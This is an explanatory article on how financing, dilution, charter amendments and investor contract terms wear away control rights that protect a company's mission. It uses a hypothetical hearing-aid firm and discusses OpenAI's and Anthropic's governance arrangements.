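# How control rights that protect a company's mission are worn away by financing and hiring

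## What a mission-protecting control right is and how it can be lost

A mission-protecting control right is a legal power over a company's decisions, held to keep the company to a stated purpose when financial incentives conflict with it. The holder, or guardian, may be a trust, a nonprofit foundation, a group of founders or a government. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have guardians, as do some old industrial firms and former state companies. The power may be as broad as choosing most of the board or as narrow as a veto over one kind of sale, and a guardian can lose it without anyone voting to abolish it.

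Fernhill is a hypothetical company that two engineers founded to make hearing aids that people on low incomes can afford. They expect investors to want higher prices one day, so they set up a purpose trust, which is a trust that serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Fernhill's charter (the certificate of incorporation, which sets out a company's share classes and their powers) lets the trust elect three of the five directors through 100 shares of a special class, Class T. These shares pay no dividends and receive nothing if the company is sold. Founders, staff and investors hold ten million common shares, which elect the other two directors and receive all dividends and any proceeds from a sale.

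An ordinary share combines an economic right, which is a claim on a company's profits or sale proceeds, with a control right, which is a power over its decisions. The founders have separated the two. Delaware, the legal home of many American companies, allows this. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* gives each share one vote by default but lets the charter change that, and the Code's *Stock and Dividends* permits classes with full, limited or no votes, whatever their claim on dividends. The same flexibility allows dual-class stock, in which one class has more votes per share than another. A golden share is a single share, usually held by a government, that carries a veto.

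### What each right can and cannot stop

Electing directors is the broadest control right, because the board decides or approves nearly everything. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs those who do. It normally chooses the officers and authorises new shares, and it must approve any merger agreement. If a rival offers to merge with Fernhill and triple its prices, three directors can block the merger by voting no.

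The trust cannot vote no itself, though. The directors it elects use their own judgment and owe their duties to the company, and if the trust has misjudged one of them, its remedy is to replace that director. The trust also cannot stop the common stockholders from selling their shares to the rival, unless the charter restricts such sales. The rival would then collect the dividends and elect two directors, while the trust would still elect three.

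A right to elect directors protects much less without a right to remove them. By default, only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause, and since the trust owns every Class T share, it can do so by written consent, without a meeting. When a trust-elected director resigns, the remaining trust-elected directors may fill the seat, so the choice can pass from the trust to people it picked years ago. The bylaws set the size of the board unless the charter fixes it, and stockholders can amend the bylaws. If they enlarged the board from five to nine, a trust with the right to elect "three directors" would lose its majority. A right to elect "a majority of the board" would prevent this.

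A guardian can hold a veto without having any board seats. The veto blocks only the decisions it lists. Stream TV Networks, whose charter came before the Delaware courts, needed a majority of its Class B stockholders to approve any sale of "all or substantially all" of its assets or intellectual property. A clause like that does not cover the sale of one minor product line. Investors negotiate similar lists for themselves, called protective provisions. A veto also doesn't let its holder initiate anything, so a guardian with only a veto cannot cut Fernhill's prices or dismiss its chief executive.

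A body that only advises has no control right. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that an ethics board usually cannot force the board of directors to act. They cite Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, which announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which was about the strongest action they could take. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose, but that duty alone does not give an outside guardian a vote.

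### How a Delaware company changes its charter

Fernhill's trust gets its power from the company's charter, and Open Casebook, a collection of law-school texts, warns that a charter is not a "forever" contract. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* sets out the procedure for changing one. The board first adopts a resolution that states the change and declares it advisable. The stockholders then vote, and the change normally needs a majority of all the outstanding stock entitled to vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Finally, the company files a certificate with the state. Only the board can start this process, and with minor exceptions it needs the stockholders' approval to complete it.

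Some amendments also need a class vote, which is the separate consent of one class of shares. The statute requires one when an amendment would change the number of authorised shares in a class, change their par value, or adversely change the class's "powers, preferences, or special rights". This applies even to a class that otherwise has no votes.

So Fernhill's trust has two protections against a charter amendment. Any amendment needs a majority of the board, which means at least one director whom the trust elected, and an amendment that deletes the Class T election right also needs the trust's consent. Careless drafting can undo the second protection. A charter may let a majority of all the stock enlarge a class without that class's consent. If Fernhill's does, the board and the common stockholders could create 1,000 more Class T shares and issue them to a friendlier holder, who would then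 outvote the trust ten to one.

The class vote is also narrower than its wording suggests. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* (2024), holders of non-voting shares objected to amendments that shielded the two companies' officers from damages for careless decisions. They argued that the right to sue was one of the "powers" of their shares, and the trial judge saw considerable merit in this reading. But they lost, because the court held that the statute covers only powers that belong to the class as such and that the charter expresses, either in its own words or through default rules of the Code. The court relied on a 1942 case in which most of the common stock had voted against creating more shares of a class that ranked ahead of it. The common stockholders had no veto because a class's relative position in the company is not one of its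 special rights. A 1993 ruling applied the same reasoning to common stockholders who complained that new preferred shares had cut their voting power below 10%.

For guardians, a class power is sharply different from a large number of votes. Fernhill's trust has a class power, the right to elect three directors. A founder who controls a company by owning 60% of the ordinary vote has no such power, and a new issue of shares can reduce that percentage without the founder's separate consent as a class. This reduction is called dilution.

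Suppose the founders had given the trust no shares, only a charter provision letting it nominate three directors. Only shareholders get class votes, so the trust would have none. The board and a majority of the common stock could remove the provision, with only the trust's own nominees in the way. The right is weak even while it exists, because trustees who block a sale that most stockholders badly want should expect the majority to respond by amending the charter. They can safely use the right only when the majority doesn't much mind. A supermajority rule helps, since a charter that requires a two-thirds vote for some action also requires a two-thirds vote to remove that requirement, but the decision still rests with people other than the trust.

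A guardian whose consent is necessary for any charter amendment can still lose its right through a merger, because a merger can replace a company's charter without amending it. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998), Avatex had created an empty subsidiary and, a day later, announced that it would merge into it. The merger would have eliminated Avatex's charter and the special rights of its preferred stockholders. They won a class vote only because their clause covered any repeal of the charter "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In an earlier case, preferred stockholders of Warner Communications, whose clause lacked those words, had no vote on a merger that converted their shares.

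Some drafters had still not learned this lesson a quarter of a century later. The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising-technology company, required two-thirds of the votes to amend certain articles. In 2024 its board proposed converting the company into a Nevada corporation, with a new charter that conflicted with some of those articles. In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that such a conversion was not an amendment under the two-thirds rule. The conversion therefore needed only a bare majority, and the chief executive already controlled about 49% of the votes.

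### Formal and real authority

A legal document can give someone the right to decide without ensuring that their wishes prevail. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions.

Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who looks for projects and recommends one. A board and its managers are one of their own examples. Each side has a favourite project, and neither knows at the outset which project is which. The principal learns the facts with probability E and the agent with probability e, and both probabilities rise with effort, which is costly. A principal who knows the facts picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If she does not know them and the agent does, she accepts the agent's recommendation, because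 some of the projects are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse. That recommendation is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the two sides' interests agree. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

The agent has real authority in the cases where he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e. Put in some invented numbers for Fernhill, treating the trust's directors as the principal and the managers as the agent. Let e be 0.9 and α be 0.5. If the directors understand 60% of what comes before them, management's choice prevails 36% of the time and the directors can expect 78% of the best possible result. If their understanding drops to 20%, management's choice prevails 72% of the time and the figure falls to 56%. Nobody has touched the charter. (In the full model e would rise as well, since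 managers put more work into proposals when they expect less interference.)

E falls when a principal has too many matters to oversee and learns little about each, or must decide quickly and signs after a cursory check. It can also fall when several principals share the benefit of vigilance, because each may leave the reading to the others. Delaware law gives stockholders less access to company records than directors. A director may examine any records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. Fernhill's trust is only a stockholder, so it must show a proper purpose and normally gets only a defined set of documents. Directors may also rely in good faith on what the officers tell them.

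The model assumes that the principal always prefers the agent's favourite project to doing nothing. This fits a mission guardian badly, because a trust might much prefer no sale to a bad one. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where one of the projects would harm the principal and the agent can prove which one it is. A principal who doesn't know which project is harmful can then refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. A guardian can therefore use its veto to get information, but only if it is really willing to say no.

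### When a loss counts as erosion

A control right has eroded when its guardian could once have stopped a given decision and now cannot, or would no longer dare to. This can be tested by choosing a decision and comparing the guardian's power over it at two dates. Suppose Fernhill's board grows from five seats to nine between the company's second and eighth years, while the trust still elects three directors. Those directors were a majority in the second year and could have blocked a sale to the rival that would triple prices, but by the eighth year they can be outvoted. Anyone with the charter and bylaws can check this.

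It is harder to show that the holders of a control right no longer dare to use it. Suppose Fernhill's board still has five seats, but the company has four weeks of cash left and its only willing lender insists on the sale. The trust's directors have the same legal powers as before, and they vote yes. Showing erosion here requires evidence of what would have happened if they had refused, and of whether they voted yes for that reason. Erosion also includes silence from trustees who owe their seats to the chief executive, but not an honest change of mind.

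The number of vetoes can't by itself show whether a trust still has real control. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules subordinates, but they add that the count needs correcting because people don't propose what they expect to be rejected. A trust that has never refused anything may be powerless, or so strong that nobody proposes anything it would reject. It may also be saving its refusals for important matters, which Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping. Better evidence, which they also suggest, is whom the decisions benefit and whom people in the organisation try to win over.

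Erosion also differs from what Schuett and his co-authors call "mission drift", the gradual shift towards profit that may follow when new investors arrive. Erosion weakens the power to stop such a shift, and either can happen without the other. Fernhill's trust might keep all its power and still approve gradual price rises, or prices might stay low for years after the trust has lost its power.

A control right can also be given up deliberately, which is not erosion. For example, the founders might conclude that the trust has become an obstacle to making good hearing aids, publish their reasons, and ask it to give up its seats. If the trustees see the accounts, get independent advice, and agree when they could refuse without causing the company to fail, the change is deliberate and may be wise. A sunset, a rule that ends a special voting right after a set time or event, is also deliberate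 if the founders argued for it openly at the start. Cases are harder to judge when there is a resolution and the guardian's signature, but the guardian signed in a week when refusing meant the company would miss payroll.

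## How issuing new shares shrinks a vote

When a company sells new shares to other people, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the total, so a shareholder's vote shrinks even if they keep all their shares. Suppose one founder of Fernhill, the hypothetical hearing-aid company, owns six million of its ten million common shares, or 60%, with one vote each. An investor agrees to buy new shares that will make up 20% of the company after the sale. Fernhill must therefore create 2.5 million shares, bringing the total to 12.5 million. The founder still owns six million shares, but they are now 48% of the total.

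In general, a holder with a fraction s of N shares owns sN shares. A financing round that sells a fraction d of the enlarged company raises the total to N/(1 − d), and dividing sN by that total leaves s(1 − d). Each later round does the same to whatever is left, so after several rounds the stake is

s(1 − d1)(1 − d2)(1 − d3)…

Startups also set aside a pool of shares for staff, which dilutes existing holders just as a funding round does. If Fernhill goes through four rounds of 20% and creates two pools of 10%, in any order, the founder's stake falls from 60% to 0.6 × 0.8⁴ × 0.9², or 19.9%.

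| Event | Founder's stake afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Start | 60.0% |
| First round | 48.0% |
| First staff pool | 43.2% |
| Second round | 34.6% |
| Third round | 27.6% |
| Second staff pool | 24.9% |
| Fourth round | 19.9% |

The founder loses the majority of votes in the first round. If the investors pay a fair price, the founder's stake is still worth as much as before, because it is a smaller fraction of a company that now has their cash. Nothing similar makes up for the lost votes, but a founder who watches only the value of the stake has little reason to object to any one round.

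These percentages are "fully diluted", meaning they count the staff pools as if staff already owned every share. Walker points out in *Real Startup Ownership Data Founders Employees and Investors* that staff cannot vote until they have earned and paid for their shares, and that many never do. Until Fernhill's staff take up their shares, the founder's 19.9% stake carries 22.8% of the votes.

### What happens to real founders

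Carta, whose software keeps startups' ownership records, publishes the median stake that founding teams hold after each round. Its *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), which covers rounds from 2021 to 2025, gives about 56% after the seed round (usually the first), 36% after the next round, Series A, and 16.1% after Series C. By then the staff pool, at 16.8%, is larger than the founders' stake. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2025* (2025) gives 23% after Series B, and Walker gives just above 11% after Series D. The samples are large, with 9,304 startups in Carta's *Founding Teams Own 35.6 Percent After Series A on Median*.

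Fernhill's founder keeps 72% of their stake through one round and one new pool. A drop from 56% after the seed round to 36% after Series A means keeping only 64%, so the worked example, if anything, understates dilution. The comparison is rough because not every company that raises a seed round reaches Series A. Founders with more bargaining power or less need for cash keep more of their stake. After Series B, the median founding team holds 27.3% at AI companies and 21.8% elsewhere.

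Founders lose control of the board as their company raises money, but not in proportion to the shares they give up. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, surveyed 6,130 American technology and life-sciences startups between 2005 and 2012. Founders owned more than half the equity in 41% of them, but founders and other insiders held more than half the board seats in only 21%. He found no significant correlation between equity ownership and board control. At Wily Technology, one of his cases, founder Lew Cirne gave investors three of the five board seats over two funding rounds. When the company next needed money, the board replaced him as chief executive.

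*Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) follows the boards of 7,780 startups from 2002 to 2017. At the first financing, founders and executives controlled 47% of boards. After the second, 36% of boards had no majority on either side, which left independent directors with the deciding vote. By the fourth, venture capitalists controlled 62%. The shift remained after adjustment for changes in ownership, so dilution explains only part of it. Investors also bargain for seats directly, and their success depends on how much the company needs their money. Among startups that first raised money in 2003, venture capitalists controlled 60% of boards after the second round. For the 2013 group, the figure was about 25%, after a large increase in the supply of private capital.

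In Wasserman's data, a company's valuation was 17.1% to 22.0% lower for each further level of control its founder kept (the chief executive's job or control of the board). He does not assume that keeping control caused the lower valuations. Some founders keep control because no investor they approached wanted to buy in.

### Terms that shift dilution onto someone else

A pre-emption right lets a holder buy enough of each new issue to keep the same percentage. Under Delaware law, stockholders have this right only if the charter grants it, though investors often get it by contract. If Fernhill raises $50 million, a holder with 20% must pay $10 million to stay at 20%, and a charitable trust or a founder whose wealth is all in Fernhill shares may not have the cash.

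A warrant is a right to buy new shares from the company later at a price fixed now. It carries no votes until its holder uses it, so a list of current votes can leave out a large future change. If a holder used warrants for 2.5 million new Fernhill shares, the founder's vote would fall from 60% to 48%, as it did in the first round, but on a date the holder chose. A guardian can also hold warrants, and if they are priced at a cent a share, the guardian can restore its percentage for almost nothing.

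Anti-dilution terms, despite the name, usually protect the price an investor paid, not the investor's percentage. They apply when the company later sells shares at a lower price. Suppose a founder owns four million of a company's ten million shares. Another two million are preferred shares that an investor bought at $10 each and that convert one-for-one into common stock. The company runs into trouble and sells two million new shares at $5. Without anti-dilution terms, the founder's stake falls from 40% to 33.3%.

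Under a "full ratchet", the investor's conversion price drops to $5 as well. The investor's $20 million now converts into four million shares, and the founder falls to 28.6%. The milder "weighted average" version sets the new conversion price at

old price × (A + B)/(A + C),

where A is the number of shares before the sale, B the number that the new money would have bought at the old price, and C the number actually sold. Here that is $10 × 11/12, or about $9.17. The investor gets 2.18 million shares and the founder ends with 32.8%. Preferred stock commonly has as many votes as the common shares it would convert into, so the founder's vote shrinks twice in a bad year, once for the new buyers and once for the old ones.

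Anti-dilution provisions can also give an investor a say over share issues that have nothing to do with a falling price. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that a simple majority of Anthropic's board can issue authorised stock. For some share issues, such as those for new employee option plans, the anti-dilution provisions take effect unless the director elected by the preferred stockholders has approved the issue.

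### Extra votes and non-voting shares

Founders can slow the loss of votes with dual-class stock. If a holder owns a fraction f of the equity in shares with k votes, and everyone else's shares have one, the holder's part of the total vote is

kf/(kf + 1 − f).

This is more than half whenever kf is greater than 1 − f, or f is greater than 1/(k + 1). With ten votes a share the line is at 9.1%. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, illustrate it with a company of 1,000 shares, where 91 ten-vote shares carry 910 votes and the other 909 shares carry 909. With twenty votes, the ratio that Lyft and Pinterest chose, the line drops to 4.8%. (For five votes Bebchuk and Kastiel print 18.2%, but the formula gives 16.7%.)

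With 19.9% of the equity, Fernhill's founder would still have 71.3% of the common vote if the founder's shares carried ten votes each. Four more rounds, each diluting the founder by 20%, would end that majority. But the formula applies only if nobody else owns ten-vote shares. If new investors insist on buying them too, the founder's vote shrinks as fast as it would with ordinary shares.

A founder's vote can even grow when other early holders sell, because most dual-class charters convert high-vote shares into ordinary ones when they are sold. In another of Bebchuk and Kastiel's examples, a founder and a venture fund each own 10 of a company's 100 shares. Their shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one, so the founder has 35.7% of the vote. When the fund sells, its shares drop to one vote each, which leaves the founder with 100 of 190 votes, a majority.

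A company can sell any amount of non-voting stock without changing anyone's percentage of the general vote. Google created such a class, and Snap sold only non-voting shares when it went public in 2017. Just after the offering, Snap's two founders held 89% of the votes with about 36% of the equity. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that the founders could reduce their combined equity to 2.8% and still hold a majority of the votes.

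The drawback is a widening gap between the votes people have and the money they have at stake. Bebchuk and Kastiel consider a controller who owns a fraction α of the equity and gets a private benefit worth B from staying in charge. A sale that raises the company's value by ΔV brings the controller α·ΔV, so they refuse it whenever ΔV is less than B/α. If B is $100 million, a controller who owns 10% turns down any gain below $1 billion, and one who owns 5% turns down any gain below $2 billion. Going from 30% to 25% raises the threshold only from $333 million to $400 million, so the harm grows faster as the stake gets smaller.

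Bebchuk and Kastiel worry about founders who serve themselves. A purpose trust has no financial stake in the company by design (α is zero), so no price gives it a financial reason to agree to a sale. Fernhill's founders would say this means the trust is working properly. But investors may pay less for the shares because the board majority loses nothing when the share price falls.

Non-voting shares may also become voting shares later, in which case issuing them only postpones the dilution of ordinary voting holders. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by business partners. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing to sell shares to the public, says that these shares generally become voting shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

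### A fixed percentage of the vote

A charter can instead give a class a set percentage of the vote and recalculate its votes as the company grows. If all the other shares together have A votes, a share that must always carry a fraction p of the total needs V votes, where V/(V + A) = p. Solving for V gives

V = Ap/(1 − p).

A class of shares with a fixed 40% of the vote has two-thirds as many votes as all other shares combined, so its number of votes rises whenever anyone else buys new shares. Ford's charter gives the founding family 40% in this way. Bebchuk and Kastiel found that the family's equity fell from 12% in 1956 to 1.78% in early 2015 while its share of the vote stayed the same. By 2017, each family share carried 36.8 votes. Comcast keeps its founding family's vote fixed at one-third by reducing the public's votes instead, though the family has less than 1% of the equity. Anthropic's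 filing describes a planned founder share with 50.1% of the vote.

The protection offered by a fixed percentage of the vote depends on which shares the percentage is based on. Suppose a founder's share carries 50.1% of the votes of Fernhill's common stock, and Fernhill then sells preferred stock that votes alongside the common and makes up 20% of the combined vote. The founder still has 50.1% of the common vote, as the formula requires, but only 40.1% of the combined vote (50.1% × 0.8). To prevent this, the charter must base the percentage on every share that votes on the question, including classes that do not exist yet.

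The percentage also has to be large enough for the decision in question. With 40%, the Ford family needs one in six of the public's votes to reach a majority. With 50.1% it would need none, unless the charter requires two-thirds. A fixed share of the general vote doesn't count in an election reserved for another class, so even 50.1% of Fernhill's common vote would not elect any of the trust's three directors.

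### A right to elect directors

New shares cannot dilute the trust's right to elect three of Fernhill's five directors, but new board seats can. If Fernhill adds one seat for a new investor, the trust's directors hold three of six votes, so they can block a proposal but not pass one on their own. If it adds a second, they hold three of seven and can neither pass nor block a proposal on their own. A right to elect m directors gives a majority only on a board of 2m − 1 seats or fewer.

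This can happen without anyone trying to weaken the trust. Startups routinely add investor and independent directors as they raise money. Ewens and Malenko found that boards averaged 3.6 members at the first financing and 4.5 over a startup's whole life.

If a shareholder has the right to elect a percentage of the board, the number of directors it can elect grows with the board. The family that controls the New York Times Company elects 70% of the directors with less than 11% of the equity. Some charters, however, tie the number of seats to the holder's stake, so dilution can still reduce it. Of five companies in Bebchuk and Kastiel's sample that went public between 2013 and 2017 with this kind of right to elect directors, two reduce the number the controller can elect as the controller's equity falls below set levels.

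Anthropic's board has grown in this way, but its guardian, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has kept its majority of seats. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes the company's 2024 charter, which was to give the trust three of five seats from that November. By October 2026, loops counted seven seats, four of them for the trust. With only three of the seven, the trust would have lost control of the board. But one of the four was vacant, so the board had three trust-elected directors and three others, with the chief executive normally entitled to break a tie. Anthropic's filing entitles the trust to a majority of the "authorized" members, a count that includes empty seats.

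### When new shares make a guardian removable

Some companies let a very large majority of stockholders remove a guardian. Suppose holders of 85% of Fernhill's common votes can dissolve its guardian trust, and a charity that supports the mission owns 20%. The other holders have 80%, so the trust is safe as long as the charity backs it. Fernhill then sells new voting shares equal to 30% of the enlarged total, and the charity buys none. Its stake falls to 20% × 0.7, or 14%. The other holders, including the new ones, now have 86%, which is enough to dissolve the trust under the same 85% rule.

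If removal takes a fraction T of the votes, a holder needs more than 1 − T to block it. A holder who starts with s keeps the block through a new issue of size d only if s(1 − d) is still greater than 1 − T, or

d < 1 − (1 − T)/s.

For the charity, the limit is 25%. Fernhill could have sold 24% and left the trust safe, or raised all the money with non-voting shares, at least until those shares converted. Under an 85% rule, a share with a fixed 15.1% of the vote would block removal permanently, so a guardian's ally needs far less than a majority.

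The effect also depends on who buys the new shares. Removal becomes harder if the buyers support the trust. It also becomes harder if they are thousands of small investors who don't vote, provided the 85% is measured against all outstanding votes and not only those cast.

Anthropic's designers deliberately included a removal rule of this kind. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls it a "failsafe". A supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grows over time. Under the 2024 charter, it was to rise from 75% to 85% of the general vote in November 2025. A separate route required set majorities of the founders' shares and of two groups of preferred stock, and either route also needed the approval of three-quarters of the board. But AI Lab Watch expected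 most of the stockholders' power over the trust to come from the unpublished trust agreement, especially the right it gives the company and some large stockholders to "enforce" the trust. It was also unclear who held each kind of stock.

Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried thinks this "kill switch" is why the arrangement can work, since trustees who fear removal will not push investors too far. That depends on whether investors could collect the votes. With the threshold at 85%, one holder with slightly more than 15% could block a removal, but a large issue of shares to other buyers could dilute that stake below 15% and end the block. It is also unclear whether the 85% figure still applies. loops found no override in the charter as Anthropic amended it in September 2026, and presumed that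 the mechanism was in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished.

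## What new investors ask for in return for money

An investor in a startup usually gets a contract as well as shares, and the contract can matter more than the votes that come with the shares. Suppose an investor offers Fernhill $50 million for 20% of the company. The new shares alone would not affect the trust's right to elect three of the five directors, but the contract's terms might.

### What each term can block or force

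A board seat gives the investor one vote, which blocks little by itself, and a director's access to company records. The trust that protects the company's mission is a stockholder and doesn't have that access, so after the round the investor may know more about the company than the trust does.

An investor's protective provisions typically cover a sale of the company, large loans, charter amendments and new shares that rank ahead of the investor's own. Formally, they only let the investor block these things, but a veto over something the company has to do is close to a power to force changes on it. When Fernhill runs short of cash, for example, it needs the investor's consent for its next round, and the investor can demand two more board seats in return.

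A drag-along clause requires everyone who signed it to join a sale that a stated majority has approved. It is meant to stop a small holder from holding out for a better price. If Fernhill's clause covers "all shares" and the trust has signed it, the trust must sell its 100 Class T shares along with everyone else's, and the buyer then elects three directors. The trust's directors could have blocked a merger, but a sale by the stockholders needs no board vote unless the clause requires one. A trust should therefore refuse to sign, or have Class T exempted.

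Investors often pay in stages. Fernhill might get $20 million now and another $30 million if regulators approve its new hearing aid. The second payment can also depend on a change to the company's structure, such as the trust giving up its board seats by 31 December. The investor cannot force the trust to agree and can only withhold the $30 million. But if Fernhill has already hired people in the expectation of that money, withholding it may force the company to close.

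Conversion to debt is harsher, because the company may have to repay money it has already received. A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares when a stated event occurs. If that event is the end of the trust's election right, and the right is still in place at the deadline, Fernhill owes back the $50 million, most of which it has already spent. The trust's directors must then choose between accepting the investor's terms and defaulting.

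### Why control follows the cash

Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, explain why even a careful, well-informed founder would agree to such terms. In their model, the founder has a project but no money. The project yields cash, which a contract can divide, and a private benefit that only the founder enjoys and cannot transfer. For a mission-driven founder, that benefit is the mission. Because no contract can settle every future decision, the founder and investor agree on who will make the decisions it leaves open.

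Say Fernhill needs $50 million, good and bad years are equally likely, and the investor receives all the cash. These invented figures show how much there is:

| | Low prices | High prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good year | $70 million | $80 million |
| Bad year | $20 million | $40 million |

The founder values keeping prices low at $30 million, whether the year is good or bad. If the founder always decides, prices stay low and the investor can expect $45 million, which is less than the $50 million needed, so there is no deal. If the investor always decides, prices go up and the investor can expect $60 million. They can also agree that the founder decides in good years and the investor in bad ones. The investor can then expect $55 million, which is enough, and the founder keeps the mission half the time.

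In a bad year, raising prices gains the investor $20 million but harms the mission, a loss the founder values at $30 million. The founder would gladly pay the investor $20 million to leave prices alone but has no cash, so the investor raises them.

The result depends on how much money Fernhill needs. Below $45 million, the founder could keep control in every year. At $57 million, the investor would need control in good years as well as bad ones. At $65 million, nobody would fund the company on any terms.

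With ordinary debt, the borrower makes the decisions while it makes its payments, and the lender gains power if it defaults. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) looked for the same pattern in 213 venture investments in 119 companies. They found that the contracts often shifted board and voting rights towards the investors if the company did badly, and back towards the founders if it did well.

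The model has a single round of funding, but a company that needs four rounds makes the bargain four times, and the first investor's promise to respect the guardian doesn't oblige the fourth to invest. Growth can help, because a company with strong sales can promise investors more cash and may win back terms it gave up earlier. Its bargaining position weakens when its needs grow faster than the cash it can credibly promise.

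The model does not fit a purpose trust well, because investors cannot pay a trust with no financial stake to accept their terms, as they sometimes can with a founder.

Ewens and Malenko found that control of startup boards shifts from founders to investors, which only partly fits the model. In the model, founders stay in charge when the startup does well. Startups that reach a fourth round have mostly done well, yet by then venture capitalists control most boards. The most likely explanation is that later rounds are much larger, so founders have to promise more. In the rounds between founder control and investor control, when often neither side has a majority, Ewens and Malenko interpret independent directors as acting partly as mediators.

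### OpenAI's deadlines

OpenAI, whose nonprofit parent controlled its business, accepted both conversion to debt and staged payment. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Press reports described the investment as convertible notes that would become shares if OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm and removed the cap on investors' returns. If it didn't do this within two years, the investors could ask for their money back.

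The next round was much larger and had a shorter deadline. On 31 March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced that it and its co-investors would put up to $40 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion, with $10 billion to be paid in April and $30 billion in December. The board had nine months to restructure the company. If it had not done so by 31 December 2025, the total would drop to $20 billion.

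OpenAI met both deadlines. It completed the recapitalization in October 2025, with the nonprofit foundation still in control, as Fortune reported. The 2024 investors' right to get their money back lapsed unused, and the cut to SoftBank's round never took effect. SoftBank announced at the end of December that it had paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment.

The investors did not get everything that a for-profit conversion could have given them. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. SoftBank paid anyway. Its condition made a restructuring urgent but did not determine the result.

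A deadline of this kind also gives more bargaining power to anyone whose consent the company needs, because delay costs the company money. Microsoft, an early investor, had held extensive rights over OpenAI's work since 2019, including a limit on how OpenAI could raise capital. It gave up that limit and its exclusive right to supply cloud computing. Fortune reported that in return Microsoft received 27% of the company (worth around $135 billion), access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, and OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. California's attorney general also obtained concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets. A guardian with a veto could bargain in the same way if it was willing to let the deadline pass. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's nonprofit directors were willing to do so, or what structure they would have chosen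 with no money at stake.

### Anthropic's investors and suppliers

Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, holders of its voting preferred stock elected one of its seven directors, Yasmin Razavi. By October 2026 the charter gave this director few special powers beyond a say over certain share issuances. Under earlier versions, loops writes, the company needed the approval of either this director or 61% of the board for matters listed in a secret agreement. Three directors out of five are 60% and four out of seven are 57%, so a bare majority elected by Anthropic's guardian, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would have needed the support of the investors' director or another director it had not elected.

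That seat ended when Anthropic went public. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust now elects four directors, and the general vote, in which the founders hold a majority, elects the other three. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest outside investors, have no ordinary votes, and any leverage they have comes from contracts.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that contracts Anthropic filed in October let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which are blacked out in the filing. A revenue target doesn't directly affect the trust, but it gives a board a reason to choose the more profitable of two plans. By Zinner's account, $20 billion was still available on conditions just before the listing. Google then bought $10 billion of shares at the offering price, so Anthropic no longer has to meet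 any conditions for that money. The $10 billion that Google can still withhold is small compared with the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from the listing and the private sale alongside it.

The chip designer Broadcom, an Anthropic shareholder, has agreed to lease the company computing equipment for five years for $125.2 billion and to lend it up to $42 billion towards the rent. Anthropic borrows by issuing notes to Broadcom in place of rent, so it receives no cash from the loan. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Interest compounds quarterly. With no repayments, a $10 billion note would grow over five years to $15.6 billion at the lower rate and $19.0 billion at the higher one.

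The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can bring in another lender. The heaviest terms apply if Anthropic defaults. According to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, Anthropic warned that certain missed payments or other failures could make a substantial part of the rent due immediately and restrict the company's use of the loan to pay that rent. This is Aghion and Bolton's middle course in a supply contract, since Broadcom gains a great deal of say only if Anthropic stops paying.

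Other creditors may be less patient than a supplier that wants to keep a large customer. In October, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described a new company, financed by those four firms, that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic.

Amazon's notes can convert into Anthropic shares only while Amazon's stake is within a 12% limit. The limit applies only to conversion, so Amazon did not break it by holding 14.6% after the listing. Notes for about 293 million shares converted at the listing, and notes for another 1.55 billion shares stayed as debt, to convert later as the limit allows. Without the limit, Amazon would have held 23.6%, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

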